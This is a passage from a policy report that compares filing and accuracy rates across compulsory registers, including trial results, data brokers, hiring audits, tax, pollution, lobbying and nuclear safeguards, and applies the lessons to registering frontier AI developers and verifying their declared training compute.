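Some of these companies had more employees than they declared. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French Companies Under-Report Their Workforce at 49 Employees to Get Around the Law?*, compared the headcounts that companies declared with headcounts from payroll records. The cluster at 49 was much weaker in the payroll records. A cluster in self-declared figures can therefore include both companies that stayed small and companies that misreported, and a second source is needed to tell them apart. For training compute, the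 nearest equivalent to payroll records is a cloud company's bills.

Officials probably couldn't find a cluster of AI models in the same way. The French researchers had many thousands of companies to compare, but only a few dozen models are anywhere near 10^25. Outside estimates of a model's compute are often wrong by a factor of three or more, which would blur any gap at the threshold. Developers' own figures would be more precise, but current European rules don't require developers to report them for models just below the threshold.

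## Whether organisations register when the law requires it

Nobody knows yet what share of frontier developers will register. New York's filing requirement begins only in January 2027, and the European Commission does not appear to have published a list of the models that providers have notified it about. Older compulsory registers in other fields give some idea of what to expect.

A filing rate is the number of organisations that filed divided by the number that should have. Anyone with access to a register can count the organisations that filed, but it is much harder to count those that should have, because an organisation that never filed has no entry and may not have been required to file. The best evidence therefore comes from registers where somebody found another way to count the organisations that failed to file.

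### Missing clinical trial results

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials (the organisations that start and control them) to post results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. For the first decade, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A regulation that took effect in 2017 made coverage depend on particular fields in each trial's register entry. It also let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay.

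A trial is normally registered long before its results are due, so the register shows when results are missing. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) counted these missing results. They downloaded the whole register as it stood on 16 September 2019 and wrote software to sort its 316,342 trials. The software excluded 294,817 that the law did not cover, 16,650 that were not yet due, and 666 whose sponsors had official permission to report late. Of the remaining 4,209 trials, sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 (40.9 per cent) and at some point for 2,686 (63.8 per cent). The other 1,523 had no results.

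The count is probably fair to sponsors. DeVito and colleagues left out any trial whose entry was too incomplete to classify. The law also makes sponsors responsible for their own entries, so a sponsor that makes a trial look overdue by entering the wrong dates is still breaking the law. The researchers could also see which sponsors had permission to be late, whereas outsiders cannot check whether an AI model falls under the EU's grace period for older models.

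Of the characteristics examined, a sponsor's experience had by far the strongest link with reporting results. The odds that a trial's results were reported were 17 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. For example, if the least experienced sponsors reported 30 per cent of their trials, the most experienced would report about 88 per cent. Companies were also more likely to report on time than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The US government had the worst record, reporting 31.4 per cent of its own trials on time, so a large organisation that knows the law well can still fail to follow it.

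Once a trial was overdue, though, companies were less likely than other sponsors to report it later. This may be because a university has often just lost track of the deadline, while a company with a legal department has more often decided not to file. Some of the companies may also have closed.

Filing has improved since, although it is uncertain by how much. In 2026 an internal FDA analysis found no results for 29.6 per cent of the trials that the law very probably covers. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5 per cent. The share without results was 36 per cent in 2019, but part of the fall may be due to sponsors having had longer to file late.

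The gap between the two recent estimates shows how much trouble an unclear test still causes. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial results to be published, says the FDA has to check each trial's files to be sure the law covers it. Outsiders can't always tell whether it does, because one of the deciding facts, whether the trial is part of an application for a new drug or device, is commercially confidential.

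### Warnings, reminders and unused fines

Fines of $10,000 a day for each of the 1,523 missing results of 2019 would have cost their sponsors about $15 million a day. The $10,000 daily fine is ten times what New York can charge a frontier developer for a missing statement, but according to TranspariMED, the FDA has never fined anyone under this law. The law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and only eight formal notices of noncompliance.

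The few warnings the FDA did send seem to have worked. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, used freedom of information law to obtain every preliminary warning from 2013 to April 2021. The FDA sent only 58 in that period, 57 of them about missing results, while thousands of trials were in breach. It told each of the 57 recipients that it would check again after 30 days and might then impose fines. By August 2021 more than 90 per cent of them had filed their results, and those who filed after the warning took a median of about three weeks. All three sponsors that had received a formal notice by then also filed within a month.

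The FDA chose whom to warn, so these sponsors may have been unusually easy to persuade. A randomised trial gives a more cautious estimate. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* reports that in 2014 Maruani and colleagues emailed a random selection of investigators to remind them that they had to post results. Six months later, 24 per cent of these investigators' trials had posted results, compared with 14 per cent where investigators got no email. That is a useful gain from an email, but three quarters of the reminded trials still had no posted results.

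On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. It wrote to everyone who very probably had an overdue result and left them to check whether the law applied, which takes much less work than reading the files. Christopher Morten, one of the three who had studied the earlier warnings, worried that the messages might be little more than a gesture. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania thought the FDA should simply start fining people.

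Which of them is right depends on why the results are missing. The FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who work in this field, accept that some do, but in their experience most failures come from missed deadlines, staff who leave, and confusion over whose job it was (*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, 2026). A reminder is enough for a sponsor that forgot, but not for one that knows about the deadline and is hiding a failed drug.

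Sponsors file far more reliably when they are seeking FDA approval for a drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials supporting new approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs between 2005 and 2014. Sponsors had registered 64 per cent of the 101 trials that were too early to fall under the 2007 law, and had posted results for 10 per cent. They had registered and posted results for all 41 trials that the law covered, mostly within 30 days of the drug's approval, even though the 2017 regulation had not yet clarified which trials were covered. McDermott points out that a company applying to sell a drug must certify that it has met its duties to ClinicalTrials.gov, so a missing result can hinder the sale.

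The sample is small, and it contains only trials that supported successful drugs, whose sponsors had less to hide. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a study of a newer class of diabetes drugs, found a similar pattern on a slightly larger scale. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 completed trials that the law covered, but for only 177 of the other 687. Company-funded trials were also much more likely to have results, so the kind of trial must explain some of the difference, but the legal duty very probably contributed.

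### Data brokers in four states

ClinicalTrials.gov has a near-complete list of candidates, but the registers of data brokers have no such list. Data brokers collect and sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship, so most people have never heard of them. California, Texas, Oregon and Vermont require brokers to register, but until recently a state had no obvious way to tell which ones hadn't registered.

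Two campaign groups found a partial answer by comparing the states' registers. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* (2025), written with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, combined five registers from the four states in April 2025. After merging related companies, it had 750 brokers that had each registered in at least one state since 2019. It then looked for each broker in the other states' registers.

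| State | Brokers missing from its register | Share of the 750 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 291 | 39% |
| Vermont | 309 | 41% |
| Oregon | 475 | 63% |
| Texas | 524 | 70% |

Some of these companies had broken no law. A broker that sells only Texans' data needn't register in California, and one that registered in Vermont in 2020 may have left the business since. States also define data brokers slightly differently. The lists contained at least one error: EFF later noted that a company listed as missing from Vermont's register had registered there in January. The comparison also can't find brokers that have registered nowhere, which presumably have the most to hide. The researchers therefore asked the states to investigate and didn't accuse any company.

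California's register of data brokers grew by nearly 100 entries, to 522, between the day the researchers copied it and June, when they published their paper. Some of the new entries are probably late filings, since the law firm Paul, Weiss gives the annual deadline as 31 January. A broker that misses the deadline owes $200 a day.

The state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, has since made that fine a real risk. It set up a "strike force" for data brokers in November 2025, and by September 2026 it had listed more than a dozen actions against unregistered brokers (CalPrivacy, 2026). Rutan & Tucker's *California Data Broker Developments* reports three penalties from August and September 2026. Cybba agreed to pay $52,400 and SalesIntel Research $36,400 for registering late, equivalent to 262 and 182 days at the daily rate. LocateSmarter has to pay $116,490, partly for breaking other privacy rules.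 CalPrivacy also warned brokers, in *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026), that a daily fine applies to wrong information in an entry.

The most useful example for an AI register is S&P Global, a large financial information company. According to JD Supra's *CalPrivacy's Latest Data Broker Crackdown*, it meant to register in January 2025 and believed it had done so, but it stayed off the register for 313 days, until CalPrivacy contacted it. It then registered promptly but still had to pay $62,600, or $200 for each day. The regulator did not need to show bad faith. But apparently neither the company nor the state noticed for most of a year that such a well-known company was missing.

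It is too early to know how much the fines have raised registration. Brokers also have more reason to stay off the register than they did in 2025. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use a single request to tell every registered broker to delete their data, and unregistered brokers avoid these requests. A full year of fines comes to $73,000, which could be less than the data is worth.

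### A hiring law that lets employers decide

New York City's Local Law 144, an AI law in force since July 2023, leaves even more to the companies. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, and must publish the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. The law covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

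Two employers can therefore use the same product but have different duties, depending on how much their managers say they rely on it, which outsiders cannot see. The city keeps no central collection of the audits, so anyone looking for one has to search the employer's website, much as they would for a Californian frontier developer's safety framework.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) measured compliance with the law four months after it took effect. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, and trained 155 students to look for the documents as a job applicant might. Each student spent up to half an hour per employer searching its website, LinkedIn and Indeed. They then wrote to the employers to ask about any documents the search had missed. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were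 advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues found no audit for 95 per cent of employers, but couldn't tell how many of these had broken the law. They call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those in breach. An employer with no audit may not use such software, may use it but have decided that the law doesn't apply, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where it is hard to find. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

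The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year. That is 50 per cent more than New York State's daily penalty for an unregistered frontier developer, so low statutory fines don't explain the result. An audit that shows bias could cost an employer more than the fine, because applicants can use it in a discrimination case. US regulators suspect discrimination when one group's success rate falls below 80 per cent of another's, and only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below that threshold. Some auditors told researchers in a related study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. If that is common, employers are publishing good results and withholding bad ones.

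The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from the law's start to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city relied on complaints, but when the state auditors rang its helpline to complain, three quarters of their calls never reached the right department. City officials checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems.

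An even larger problem, at least for anyone designing a register, is how the city picked those 32 companies. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that they came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies with published audits. The city was therefore checking the companies that had filed and ignoring those that had not. The Comptroller told it to look for the others. The city agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full, but not that one. It saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it had too few staff to look for any. (Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.)

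### Who owns a company

Ownership registers are relevant here because they are the largest compulsory registers of organisations, and because an office that wants to know who owns or controls an AI developer may have to rely on them.

A UK company comes into existence by registering with Companies House, which therefore has a record of every one. Companies must also name their "people with significant control", roughly the beneficial owners. For years Companies House accepted most of this information without checking it, so someone setting up a shell company could give an invented name or the name of a real person who had never heard of the company. Since 18 November 2025, directors and controlling owners have had to prove who they are. Companies House (2025) says that it is unlawful to act as a director without doing so, and that a controlling owner who doesn't may also be committing an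 offence.

Many directors and owners of UK companies have not met the legal requirement to confirm their identity. Figures obtained by Spotlight on Corruption for *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) show that Companies House sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026, nearly one for every five of the 5.5 million companies on the register. Official figures in Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026) show that 55 per cent of directors and 42 per cent of controlling owners had confirmed their identity by the end of June. These are interim figures, since the transition period ran until 17 November. They also don't show how many entries were false, because a genuine director can easily ignore a letter and a fraudster with a stolen passport might pass the check.

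The rate is lower for owners than for directors, which is a problem for a register meant to show who is behind a shell company. ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* explains that someone who is both a director and an owner has to submit a personal code separately for each role. Part of the reason for the lower rate may be that some people submit the code for one role and assume it covers both.

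The United States abandoned most of a comparable federal register soon after starting to build it. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, which expected the rule to cover some 32 million companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States and kept the duty only for foreign companies registered to do business there. A Texas company like Hao Global, which bought smuggled chips using a fake address, therefore doesn't have to report its owners. If a private AI developer lists its owners on New York's form, the state can't check them against a federal list. Filing rates wouldn't show this gap, because they count only companies that are required to file.

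### What goes with high filing

Put side by side, the registers differ most in what an organisation loses by not filing.

| Register | Clear test of who must file? | Does the authority know the candidates? | What does a non-filer lose? | Fines so far | What researchers or officials found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trial results, 2019 | Mostly | Yes | Usually nothing | None | 64% filed, 41% on time |
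| US trials behind new neuropsychiatric drugs, to 2014 | Not yet | Yes | Possibly permission to sell the drug | None | All 41 filed |
| California data brokers, 2025 | Fairly | Only some | Little | A few, many more since | 39% of known brokers missing |
| New York City hiring audits, 2023 | No | No | Nothing | Rare, if any | 5% of employers with city jobs posted one |
| UK identity checks, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | The right to act as a director | Mostly letters instead | 55% of directors, 42% of owners |

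The trials behind approved drugs had the highest compliance rate, although the test was still unclear and the FDA fined nobody. This suggests that withholding a benefit works better than the other measures discussed here, as long as somebody checks the filing before granting the benefit. In theory British directors have just as much to lose, but an unverified director can keep running the company until someone objects. China's filing system for chatbots, described earlier, is closer to the drug approvals, because app stores must check for the filing number before they carry the product.

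A clear test and a known population seem to help mainly by letting the authority identify whom to pursue. The American trials more or less had both by 2019, and sponsors still missed most of their deadlines. But DeVito and colleagues could list each missing trial, and the FDA could write to its sponsor. In New York City nobody can draw up such a list, so the authority doesn't know whom to write to. The British figures also show that even a clear duty can cause problems when it falls on millions of people at once.

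The evidence on fines is the thinnest. California has fined brokers, but nobody has yet measured whether more brokers register as a result. The FDA got good results by sending individual sponsors warnings that mentioned a fine it had never imposed. Such warnings could stop working once sponsors realise the FDA does not impose the fine, but it had sent so few that most sponsors had no occasion to find out. CalPrivacy publishes its penalties, so brokers it has not contacted can also learn of them. The FDA did not publish its preliminary warnings, though Ramachandran and colleagues wanted it to.

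This evidence is not experimental, except for Maruani's emails, which went to people chosen at random. The registers cover different industries, the researchers counted differently, and drug companies differ from data brokers in many ways besides the rules they face.

### Few, large and closely watched

Frontier developers should be more likely to register than nearly all of these organisations. New York's office has only a handful of likely candidates to telephone, while the FDA had to follow up with more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The well-known developers are also large and have lawyers who follow the legislation, and some lobbied over it. Experienced sponsors were by far the best at reporting trials. The well-known developers will probably all file in New York, and the trial figures are no reason to expect a third of them to fail to do so.

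With so few developers, however, a percentage means very little. Suppose six developers have to file and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is missing is then 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 per cent. This matters more than one missing trial out of 4,209, which hardly affects what doctors know, because the missing developer could be the one with the most dangerous model. Even a large, well-known company can be missing by mistake, as S&P Global was from California's register for 313 days.

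The European duty is more like the trial rules than New York's is, because a provider has to notify each model separately. A company can notify one model and overlook the next, as a university does with its trials. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that there will be 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. If providers notified 95 per cent of them, about four would be missing, and the number would grow as more models crossed the threshold. A published list would let outsiders look for gaps, but they would face the difficulty that Wright and colleagues describe. A compute threshold is a much better test than whether software "substantially assists" a manager, but only the developer knows how much compute its model used. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether an unlisted model was unlawfully missing or had used only 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and fell below the threshold.

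AI developers' reasons for not registering are likely to differ as well. If Wicks and Clissold are right, most missing trials result from confusion, which is why reminders help. Officials will telephone any well-known AI company that forgets to register. After that, the developers still missing will mostly be ones that officials have never heard of, and so can't remind, or ones that have deliberately not filed and won't change their minds because of a reminder. The closest equivalent in the older registers is data brokers that have not registered in any state, and their number can't be determined from the comparison of 750 brokers.

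## What makes declared information accurate

A developer that files on time can still file a false figure. Nobody knows how often developers misreport training compute, because European notices are confidential and New York's form doesn't cover training compute. Tax offices, environmental agencies and nuclear inspectors have dealt with self-declared figures for decades, and in a few cases researchers have compared the declared figures with the true ones.

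### Income that somebody else reports

The best evidence comes from a Danish experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers, described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half alone. Employers and banks report most people's wages and interest directly to the authority, while other income, such as the profits of a small business, appears only on the taxpayer's own return. The auditors' corrections therefore gave separate evasion rates for the two kinds of income.

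The NBER working-paper version of *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat? Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* found that Danish taxpayers evaded 0.3 per cent of the income that somebody else also reported and 37 per cent of the income that only they reported. Somebody else reported 95 per cent of all income, so the overall evasion rate was only about 2 per cent. The paper concludes that rich countries have low tax evasion more because of this reporting by others than because of moral reluctance to cheat.

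The researchers couldn't choose at random whose income a third party would report, so part of the gap may come from differences between employees and business owners. But one rate is more than a hundred times the other, so differences in character are unlikely to explain all of it. The 37 per cent figure is also probably too low, since auditors miss some cash income.

The following year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers in both groups. It told some that it would certainly audit them and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters raised self-reported income, and that the higher audit probability raised it more. People whom the authority had audited the year before also declared more. So taxpayers seem to respond to the chance of detection, and an authority can raise their estimate of that chance with an inexpensive letter.

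For an AI register, the Danish result suggests asking which parts of a compute figure somebody else could report. Of the inputs to the hardware formula, the number of chips and how long they ran appear on a cloud company's invoice, and the chip's maker publishes their peak speed. Only utilisation depends on the developer's word. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak speed, a developer could report 20 per cent and halve its total, but a claim of 4 per cent would look implausible for a large training run. Reports from cloud companies would therefore limit how far a developer could lie, even if they didn't establish the exact figure.

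Developers that own their data centres have no cloud company to report on them, just as the Danish self-employed have no employer to do so. An employer also has a financial reason to report accurately, because it deducts wages from its taxable profit and so loses money if it helps a worker hide them. A cloud company has no comparable reason to contradict a good customer, although its invoices go into accounts that an outside auditor checks.

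### Auditors chosen by the company

Where no third party has the facts, a government can require an outside audit. How well this works depends heavily on who hires the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to have a private firm audit their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

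The researchers changed the auditing system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers soon repeated the auditors' readings at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported readings that clustered just below the legal limit. They found that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the repeat readings put the share at 59 per cent. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the factory wasn't paying them. Factories under the new system later cut their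 pollution, presumably because they could no longer buy a good report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of the random assignment, the central fund and the repeat readings mattered most. A large Western auditing firm also may not behave like a small one in Gujarat, because a firm with hundreds of clients has more to lose from a scandal than from angering one client.

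Even so, the proposals for auditing AI developers resemble Gujarat's old system. Developers would hire their own auditors to meet the White House deadline of 31 December 2026. New York's RAISE bill, as introduced, would also have required large developers to hire auditors to verify their compliance. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither New York nor California kept an audit requirement in its final law, and predicts that campaigners will try again. If they succeed without changing who picks the auditor, an audited compute figure of 0.95 × 10^25 may be little more reliable than an unaudited one.

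Random assignment would be hard to copy exactly, because few firms can audit a frontier training run and some of those already work for the developers. A regulator could still choose the auditor and hold the audit fee. Having officials repeat part of the auditor's work is probably the easiest measure to adopt. An auditor who knows that an official may recalculate a fifth of the figures has a reason to get them all right.

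### Emissions reports and measured air

American factories have reported their releases of toxic chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory since the late 1980s, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. Factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, much as AI developers estimate compute.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the emissions factories declared with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. Factories had reported large reductions, but the levels of those chemicals in the air had not always fallen to match. This suggests that some of the reported reductions did not happen, though it doesn't prove that any particular factory lied, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other factories, and wind moves pollution around.

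They also tried a test that needs no monitor near the factory. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, the share that begins with the digit d is about

log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Under Benford's law, about 30 per cent of the numbers in many datasets begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. People who invent or round numbers tend to spread the first digits differently. De Marchi and Hamilton applied the test where readings from pollution monitors roughly followed Benford's law, so honest reports should have followed it too. Reports for lead and nitric acid, both tightly regulated, did not.

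The digit test would be useless for an AI register because it needs hundreds of numbers that vary widely. A European list would have a few dozen, nearly all within a factor of 100 of one another. The comparison with monitors is easier to transfer, with electricity use in place of air quality. It would have the same weakness, because a power meter records the electricity used by the whole data centre, not just by the training run.

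Errors in the inventory include overstatements as well as understatements. ProPublica sent a reporter to Portland, Oregon, where the declared emissions implied an alarming danger to people nearby, and the reporter found that none of it was true. The figures had been public on the EPA's website, yet they had prompted no outcry or enforcement. Publication alone would apparently have done nothing to reduce the emissions if they had been real. A developer might also overstate its computing power by accident. For example, if it entered its chips' peak speed and forgot to adjust for utilisation, its figure would be more than double the true one.

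The agency's own totals were not always right either. In 2019 the EPA's inspector general warned that published data on hazardous releases from public sewage works were inaccurate. infoDOCKET's *EPA’s Inspector General Issues Management Alert* (2019) explains that the inspector general's staff came across the discrepancies while auditing how late reports affected the agency's annual analysis.

The EPA can find the worst mistakes cheaply by telephoning factories. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, it calls those whose releases changed most since the previous year, those with the largest releases, and those with implausible entries, such as almost no release to the air of a chemical that evaporates easily. An AI office could likewise call a developer whose new flagship model reportedly took a tenth of the compute of the last one, even though its cluster had doubled in size. The developer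 would have to explain the drop, and might have a good reason, such as an efficient design like DeepSeek's.

### A random sample of lobbyists

Targeted calls find strange entries but miss false ones that look ordinary. An office needs a random sample to estimate how many of those there are. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, each year checks a random sample of the reports that lobbyists file about their clients, income and political donations.

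For GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the nineteenth of these reviews, auditors sampled 101 quarterly reports, interviewed the lobbyist behind each one and asked for supporting documents such as invoices and calendars. They also sampled 160 donation reports and compared them with the Federal Election Commission's database, which gets its figures from campaigns and political committees.

| What GAO checked | Estimate for all reports |
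|---|---|
| Lobbyist had papers to support the income or expenses reported | 94% |
| Lobbyist had papers for every individual named as lobbying | 80% |
| Report may have left out a lobbyist's earlier government post | 22% |
| Donation report left out at least one donation | 7% |

The samples are small, so the estimates are rough. The 22 per cent could be as low as 13 or as high as 31. Among the reports with records to check the amounts against, about 2 per cent were wrong by $10,000 or more. Most lobbyists seem to report their income honestly, but are more careless about other facts that may matter as much to the public.

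The check also improves the reports. Lobbyists amended nine of the 101 quarterly reports, including three after they learned of the review but before their interviews. They also amended all 14 donation reports in which GAO found something missing, although one lobbyist added only one of two missing donations.

GAO mostly compares a lobbyist's report with the lobbyist's own papers, which a dishonest lobbyist could also falsify. Lobbyists don't have to keep these papers, though congressional guidance recommends keeping them for six years. The donation check is stronger because it compares the report with other people's records.

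New York's office can examine every entry, since it will have only half a dozen or so developers to cover. Sampling makes more sense in Europe. If providers notify the 77 models that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2026, and the AI Office examines ten of them closely each year, a false notice has a 13 per cent chance of being examined that year. The Danish letters suggest that even this low a chance would lead providers to take more care if the Office announced the plan in advance.

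GAO can confirm that the information in a lobbying report is accurate, but the law behind its review doesn't require auditors to look for lobbyists who never registered, or to check whether the reports cover all the lobbying that took place. This limit would matter more for AI than it does for lobbying.

### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing from it. A country that truthfully declares 100 kilograms of enriched uranium and hides another 20 has made a correct but incomplete declaration.

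Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check it under an agreement with each country. For years the inspectors mainly checked that declarations were correct, by measuring the declared material in the declared places and making sure that none was missing. The IAEA acknowledges in a booklet that the system concentrated on what states had declared until the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, which Iraq had run despite a full agreement with the agency. Inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, where some of the secret work went on in buildings they had no right to enter.

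Inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given them much wider powers. According to an IAEA account of the early inspections, the press had speculated for years with little hard information. National governments supplied what there was, in edited form. One of the first aims of a team of 35 was to trace a suspected programme to enrich uranium in centrifuges. Iraq did have one, but its largest effort used giant magnets, a method that most experts considered obsolete. The governments' information was good enough to justify a search, which uncovered more than the inspectors had expected from it.

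From 1992 the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed that inspections had to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In December 1993 the agency's staff presented Programme 93+2, a plan to assess the technical, financial and legal aspects of stronger inspections (IAEA). Some measures needed no new law. Inspectors began wiping surfaces at declared sites and testing the dust for particles of enriched uranium, which can reveal undeclared work. They also made more use of satellite images and information from other governments.

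Other measures needed each country's agreement, and the agency put these into a model treaty, the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) devotes the first of its three volumes to the groundwork from 1991 to 1996. A country that accepts the protocol declares much more than its nuclear material, including its uranium mines, related research and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can then visit more places at short notice.

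The change was a response to South Africa and North Korea as well as Iraq, according to PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations with people who took part. North Korea said that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, so the declaration wasn't even correct. South Africa had given up its bombs and had to prove that it had nothing left. It opened years of operating records from its enrichment plants so that inspectors could work out how much uranium the plants must have produced.

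The agency now words its conclusions to fit what it has checked. In its statement for 2006, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, it concluded only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use in 78 countries that had a full agreement in force but no Additional Protocol. It reached the same conclusion about Iran, and added that it had made no progress in determining whether Iran's declarations were complete.

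An AI regulator could be equally exact, confirming that a notified model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train without suggesting that the developer has no other models. To check whether the declaration is complete, it would need records comparable to South Africa's, such as a year of chip logs to compare with the declared work. A developer with nothing to hide might welcome this check, since it has no other way to prove that it has no secret model.

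A training run is harder to verify than uranium enrichment. Inspectors can find particles of enriched uranium years later, but a chip shows no trace of a training run once someone deletes the logs. An AI regulator's task is easier in one respect, because a legislature can require developers to keep logs and admit inspectors, whereas the IAEA needed each country to accept the Additional Protocol.

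### When a developer finds its own mistake

Suppose a developer files an estimate of its compute in good faith, and an engineer discovers three months later that it was wrong. If correcting it brings the full penalty, the developer has a reason to keep quiet, because the penalty is certain if it reports the error and only possible if it doesn't. It may also stop checking its old figures to avoid finding more mistakes.

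Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much lighter the penalty should be for those who come forward. Let F be the full penalty, p the chance of detection and r the penalty for an offender who owns up. Owning up is the cheaper choice when

r < p · F

If the penalty F is $1 million and the chance p of incurring it is 20 per cent, an offender who stays silent expects to pay $200,000 on average. An authority that charges $190,000 for a confession should therefore get one. This hardly weakens deterrence, because someone deciding whether to break the rule now expects to pay $190,000 instead of $200,000. The authority no longer has to investigate the people who confess, so it can save that money or spend it on looking for the others. Offenders who dislike risk also gain, because they swap a small chance of a very large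 penalty for a certain but moderate one.

The result depends on setting r close to p · F. If confessing carried no penalty, a developer could understate its compute, benefit for a year and then correct the entry. A developer that can still confess after an inspector writes to it will wait until then, because the letter raises p from 20 per cent to nearly 100. The EPA's policy for companies that find their own violations deals with both problems. The agency waives the punitive part of the fine only if the company reports within 21 days of the discovery and before the government starts asking, and it can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule.

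The authority also has to estimate p, and it knows least about the offences it has never detected. Some developers won't confess however much the penalty is reduced, such as one whose true figures would reveal that it had used banned chips. A lighter penalty mainly helps with honest mistakes and with small lies that somebody now regrets.

New York's law has no such discount for the disclosure statement, and it does not specify when the $1,000 daily penalty for false information begins. If the penalty runs from the day of filing, it discourages developers from correcting their own mistakes. A developer that finds and corrects a mistake after 100 days could owe $100,000, while staying silent would cost an expected $36,500 if the office had a 10 per cent chance of noticing within the year. If the penalty begins only when the office points out the mistake, a developer has no financial reason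 to correct it sooner, because it would also pay nothing if it waited for the office's letter and then corrected the entry promptly.

The New York act comes closest to leniency in its rule on safety frameworks. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that a large developer may not make materially false statements about following its framework, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This exception protects honest mistakes, but it depends on what the developer believed when it made the statement, not on whether it later corrected it.

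### What staff can report

Some false figures will pass all of these checks. If a developer owns its chips and understates their utilisation by a quarter, the invoices won't show it, and the power meter may not either. The engineers who ran the training would know the figure was false, and a large run involves many engineers.

California gives staff at frontier developers more protection than New York does. Its SB 53 bars a developer from silencing or punishing employees who report dangers or breaches of the law, though it covers only those who work on the risk of serious incidents. Under the text on FindLaw, the developer must tell these employees of their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending them a written notice each year that they must acknowledge. Large developers must also run a channel for anonymous reports and give anyone who files a report monthly updates on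 what they have done about it. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that officers and directors must see the reports at least every three months, except for anyone a report accuses.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that all employees, covered or not, can most likely use the internal channel to report a breach of the law. An engineer who knew that the company had crossed the threshold and published no framework could therefore probably use it. But LawAI also holds that an ideal law would protect everyone able to spot a serious risk, which SB 53 does not do. An internal report about a false figure would also eventually reach the managers of the company that filed the figure.

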